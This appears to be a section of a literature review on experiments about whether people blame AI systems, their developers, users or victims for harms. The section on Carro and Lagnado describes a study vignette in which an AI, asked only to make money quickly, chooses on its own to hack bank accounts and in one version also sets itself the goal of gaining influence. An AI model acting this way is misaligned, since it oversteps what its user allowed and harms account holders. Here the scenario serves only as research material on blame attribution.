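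## Experiments by others to 2026: does a human-like AI draw blame away from people?

Tanibe and Karasawa claim that people do not treat an AI as an agent separate from the humans who make and use it. They based this claim on a comparison of people who judged an accident differently, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if the machine seemed more like a person. Other researchers have since given the machine a new label, a hobby or more freedom to choose, and measured how people assigned blame. In most of these experiments, people blamed the machine more but seldom blamed its makers less.

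### Calling a machine a robot

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave 145 people short accounts of accidents that differed only in whether a "machine" or an "autonomous robot" injured someone. In one account, a metal rod it was moving went through the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. On seven-point scales, the label "autonomous robot" raised perceived agency by 0.27 and blame by 0.29. In a second study of 143 people, the increases were 0.30 and 0.35, and participants perceived almost no capacity for experience under either label.

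The theory predicts this, and the added agency statistically accounted for part of the added blame. But the effect is small, and one of the three blame items was about whether the machine had caused the accident, so some of the increase may reflect judgments about cause rather than blame.

Participants in the first study also blamed the manager in charge of safety, and did so equally whether a robot or a machine caused the harm. In a third study, 282 people read about a military robot that fired its machine gun in a raid, after which a civilian girl died. Blame for the robot averaged 2.95 when it was described as crude and 3.53 when it was described as sophisticated. Blame for the commanding officer averaged 5.03 and 5.02, respectively.

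These results suggest that people who blame a machine are not simply blaming the humans behind it. Dawtry and Callan increased the blame participants gave the robot without changing the blame they gave the humans, so participants apparently judged the two separately. The results also support Tanibe and Karasawa's finding that blaming the machine does not excuse people, although the humans in these studies were supervisors and operators, not manufacturers.

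### Dividing blame or rating it

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested for scapegoating, in which blaming an AI reduces the blame placed on someone else. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that tagged Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI got less than 8% on average. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much mind people perceived in the AI was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

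Joo then made some of the AIs more human-like. In the second study, some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and likes Star Wars, while others read about a nameless program that did the same harm. Participants rated each party's fault separately. In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and for some of them the AI was called Tony and described as playing the guitar. Participants again divided 100% of the blame among the parties.

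| Party | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, human-like AI | Separate rating (1–7), plain AI | Separate rating (1–7), human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Programmer | 22.5 | 25.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Company | 29.5 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Company's AI team | 31.0 | 30.1 | not asked | not asked |
| Government | 11.2 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The human-like AI received more blame in both formats. The company's blame fell only when participants had a fixed total to divide. When they rated each party separately, the company's blame rose slightly, though not significantly.

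Asking people to divide 100% of the blame can produce a trade-off by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reader rates blame from 0 to 10 and gives a plain AI 2 and the company 6. Dividing 100% in the same proportions, she would give the AI 25% and the company 75%. If the AI is then given a name and a guitar, she might raise its rating to 6 and leave the company's at 6. Each share is now 50%, so the company appears to have lost a third of its blame, although she blames it exactly as much as before. Even if she raised the company's rating to 9, its share would still fall from 75% to 60%.

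Tanibe and Karasawa used separate ratings in 2017, which was the better choice for their purpose. The ratings of the AI and the manufacturer tended to rise together slightly, whereas the AI's and the company's shares in Joo's first study correlated at −0.44. If Tanibe and Karasawa had asked for percentages, they might well have reported that blaming the AI draws blame away from its maker.

Because the total is fixed, someone's share must fall when the AI's rises, but that doesn't determine whose. The company lost about six points while the programmer gained three, so participants may have moved blame off the company specifically. Joo suggests that a company's role is vague enough to allow this, whereas it is hard to separate a programmer from the program. The evidence for a real shift is thin, however. Joo analyzed the third study with one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the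 predicted direction, and neither the AI's gain nor the company's loss would be significant under the usual two-tailed test.

### Mock jurors who lose the AI as an option

American juries often divide fault by percentage, so fixed totals also occur outside questionnaires. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to accidental harm. In one case, a scammer cloned a woman's voice from her videos and faked her kidnapping, and her husband failed to check the story. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

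In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. If they had meant the company, they should have given the AI's share to the company in the second round. Nguyen and colleagues found that jurors instead gave some of it to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

That range is too wide to say how common the shift is, and a juror who just scaled up the remaining shares to reach 100% would have raised everyone's. The jurors had also received training in legal tests of carelessness, causation and foreseeability, so they may have been applying rules more than expressing blame. Still, the finding limits Tanibe and Karasawa's conclusion, because people may trace an AI's behaviour back to humans but not necessarily to its maker. A larger share of the fault can cost a victim money, because American courts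 commonly reduce compensation by the victim's share.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, studied failures with no obvious culprit, whereas the robots in Dawtry and Callan's stories plainly did the damage. They had 48 Japanese people in their twenties play a money game against a woman, a small robot called Sota and a computer, ten rounds with each. In every round, both players chose either to ask for more or to give way. If only one asked for more, that player won 100 yen and the other won 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither won anything.

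The partner asked for more in six rounds and gave way in four, in random order. The researchers had falsely told participants that earlier players averaged 500 yen, so everyone seemed to have done badly. Participants then rated how much they and the partner had each caused the poor result, and how responsible each was for it.

The more agency participants saw in the robot, the less they attributed the failure to it (a correlation of −0.40 for cause and −0.43 for responsibility). Participants who saw more experience in the robot held it more responsible (0.34). Neither link appeared for the computer. To explain the result for agency, Kawai and colleagues suggest that people doubt a clever partner made the mistake when the cause is unclear. That seems right for a game, where planning and memory help a player win.

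The scores compare the partner with the participant, so a low score for the robot may come from participants blaming themselves. Kawai and colleagues point out that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves, so the result might be weaker or absent elsewhere. The game also had no manufacturer to blame, so it does not test Tanibe and Karasawa's main claim. It does support their doubts about the theory they started from, because perceived agency again did not lead to blame in any simple way.

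*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) reports four experiments that also left the culprit unclear. The 1,801 participants, from English-speaking countries, read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. The second member was either an AI or a human colleague. An audit found that the team had, for instance, discriminated against applicants, but it did not identify which member was at fault. Participants moved a slider between the two members to show who they thought was responsible.

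The human's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when participants imagined themselves in the team, although they had an obvious motive to blame the machine. In the last experiment, they assigned themselves 56 points out of 100 when working with an AI and 45 when working with a human colleague. When the employee was a stranger called Jo, they assigned Jo 64 and 55 points.

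The shift is relative to results with a human colleague. In the first experiment, participants paired with an AI gave themselves 48 points and the AI slightly more than half. The slider also fixed the total, so every point taken off the AI went to the human. Participants who thought the software company was at fault could not indicate that.

Nyilasy and colleagues also examined why people made the shift. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, and in the second experiment this accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. In the fourth, they also saw less mind in the AI, but that did not predict how much responsibility they assigned. People may care less about whether an AI can think than about whether it is free to act on what it thinks. A bank's AI, for example, might be highly intelligent and still work within limits that humans set. This interpretation closely fits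 Tanibe and Karasawa's view and could explain why participants in 2021 who credited autonomous machines with intention did not see the manufacturer as less of a cause.

The comparison somewhat favoured autonomy, though. Participants rated both autonomy and responsibility on sliders between the two teammates, but rated the teammate's mind on a seven-point scale, and answers to questions in a similar format tend to agree. The mind scale also combined planning with understanding how others feel, so the study could have missed a separate effect of agency.

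### The passenger in the driverless car

Zhai and colleagues found that people hold passengers in driverless cars more responsible for an accident than passengers in ordinary taxis. An AI therefore draws less blame away from a passenger than a human driver does. This is the reverse of what discounting would predict if people saw the AI as a driver like any other, and it supports Tanibe and Karasawa.

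Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to participants expecting people who use driverless cars to foresee the possible consequences. The freedom to intervene cannot explain both results, because the bank employee in Nyilasy's stories could perhaps have checked the AI's work, but a passenger has nothing to check. Choosing to rely on an AI may be enough to make a person seem responsible for it. Tanibe and Karasawa's 2017 study could not have shown this because it did not compare the AI with a human taxi driver.

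### An AI that decides to rob a bank

The most detailed challenge is *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026). They recruited 689 people from the United Kingdom and the United States for five experiments about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. In the misuse version, a man called Henry Brown orders the AI to hack the accounts. In the misalignment version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses hacking by itself. In a more extreme version, the AI also chooses the goal, to gain influence. The fourth experiment added a developer who either released the AI despite worrying test results or failed to test it properly. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100. The table gives the average blame ratings.

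| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both goal and method | 49 | 73 | not in story |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI chose the crime, participants blamed it much more than the man who had asked for money. They also rated the AI as more of a cause than the man (80 versus 51). This contradicts the general form of Tanibe and Karasawa's claim, since people evidently can treat an AI as an agent separate from its user.

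However, people treat the AI as a lesser agent. In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Brown an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

The user's blame may have fallen from 87 to 50 because Brown is a criminal in one story and merely careless in the other, rather than because of discounting. He would deserve less blame in the second story even if he had asked a human. A fair test would keep his conduct the same and change only the AI.

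The developer's ratings come closer to such a test. When the AI chose the crime instead of following orders, its own blame was about 20 points higher and the developer's was no lower. Participants blamed the developer more than the AI in both stories. The experiment therefore strongly supports the Japanese finding that an AI's autonomy does not reduce the blame on its makers. But this developer had cut corners in both stories, unlike Tanibe and Karasawa's manufacturer, so the experiment does not show that people would blame a careful developer.

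Adding the developer to the misalignment story lowered the blame on Brown, the user, from 50 to 36, even though the new version had him go grocery shopping and leave the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame hardly changed. Participants gave separate ratings, so blaming the developer did not require them to blame Brown less. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human in the story changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

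Their fifth experiment complicates that conclusion. They split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, and the user's blame in the misalignment story fell from 50 to 28. The story involved no additional human, so splitting the AI in two seems to have been enough to draw blame away from the user. The drops of 14 and 22 points both come from comparing experiments with different participants, who were not randomly assigned between them, so both need confirming within a single experiment.

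### Why the results differ

The results of the two papers from spring 2026 seem to conflict, since blame goes to the AI in one and moves towards the human in the other. Differences between the stories probably explain this. In Carro and Lagnado's misalignment story, readers learn that the AI "took the initiative", while Nyilasy and colleagues do not say who erred. People may assume that an AI was doing what humans set it up to do unless the story rules this out. Tanibe and Karasawa's self-driving car falls between these cases, because it did all the driving but braked late, which sounds more like a malfunction than a choice. If so, their claim describes how people judge an AI by default, but is a poor description of how they judge an AI that visibly makes a decision.

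The participants' country is a less likely explanation for most of the gap, because people in Britain and North America kept blaming the humans in charge of a robot, much as the Japanese participants kept blaming the manufacturer. Country might explain why the link between agency and blame was positive in Dawtry and Callan's studies and negative in Kawai's. But those studies also differed in nearly every other way, so only running the same experiment in both places could isolate the effect of country.

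The wording of the questions also matters. Joo, Nyilasy and colleagues, and Carro and Lagnado asked about fault, blame or responsibility in general. Unlike Tanibe and Karasawa in 2021, they did not ask separately who must deal with the harm. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey by Lima and others that fits this distinction. Respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more.
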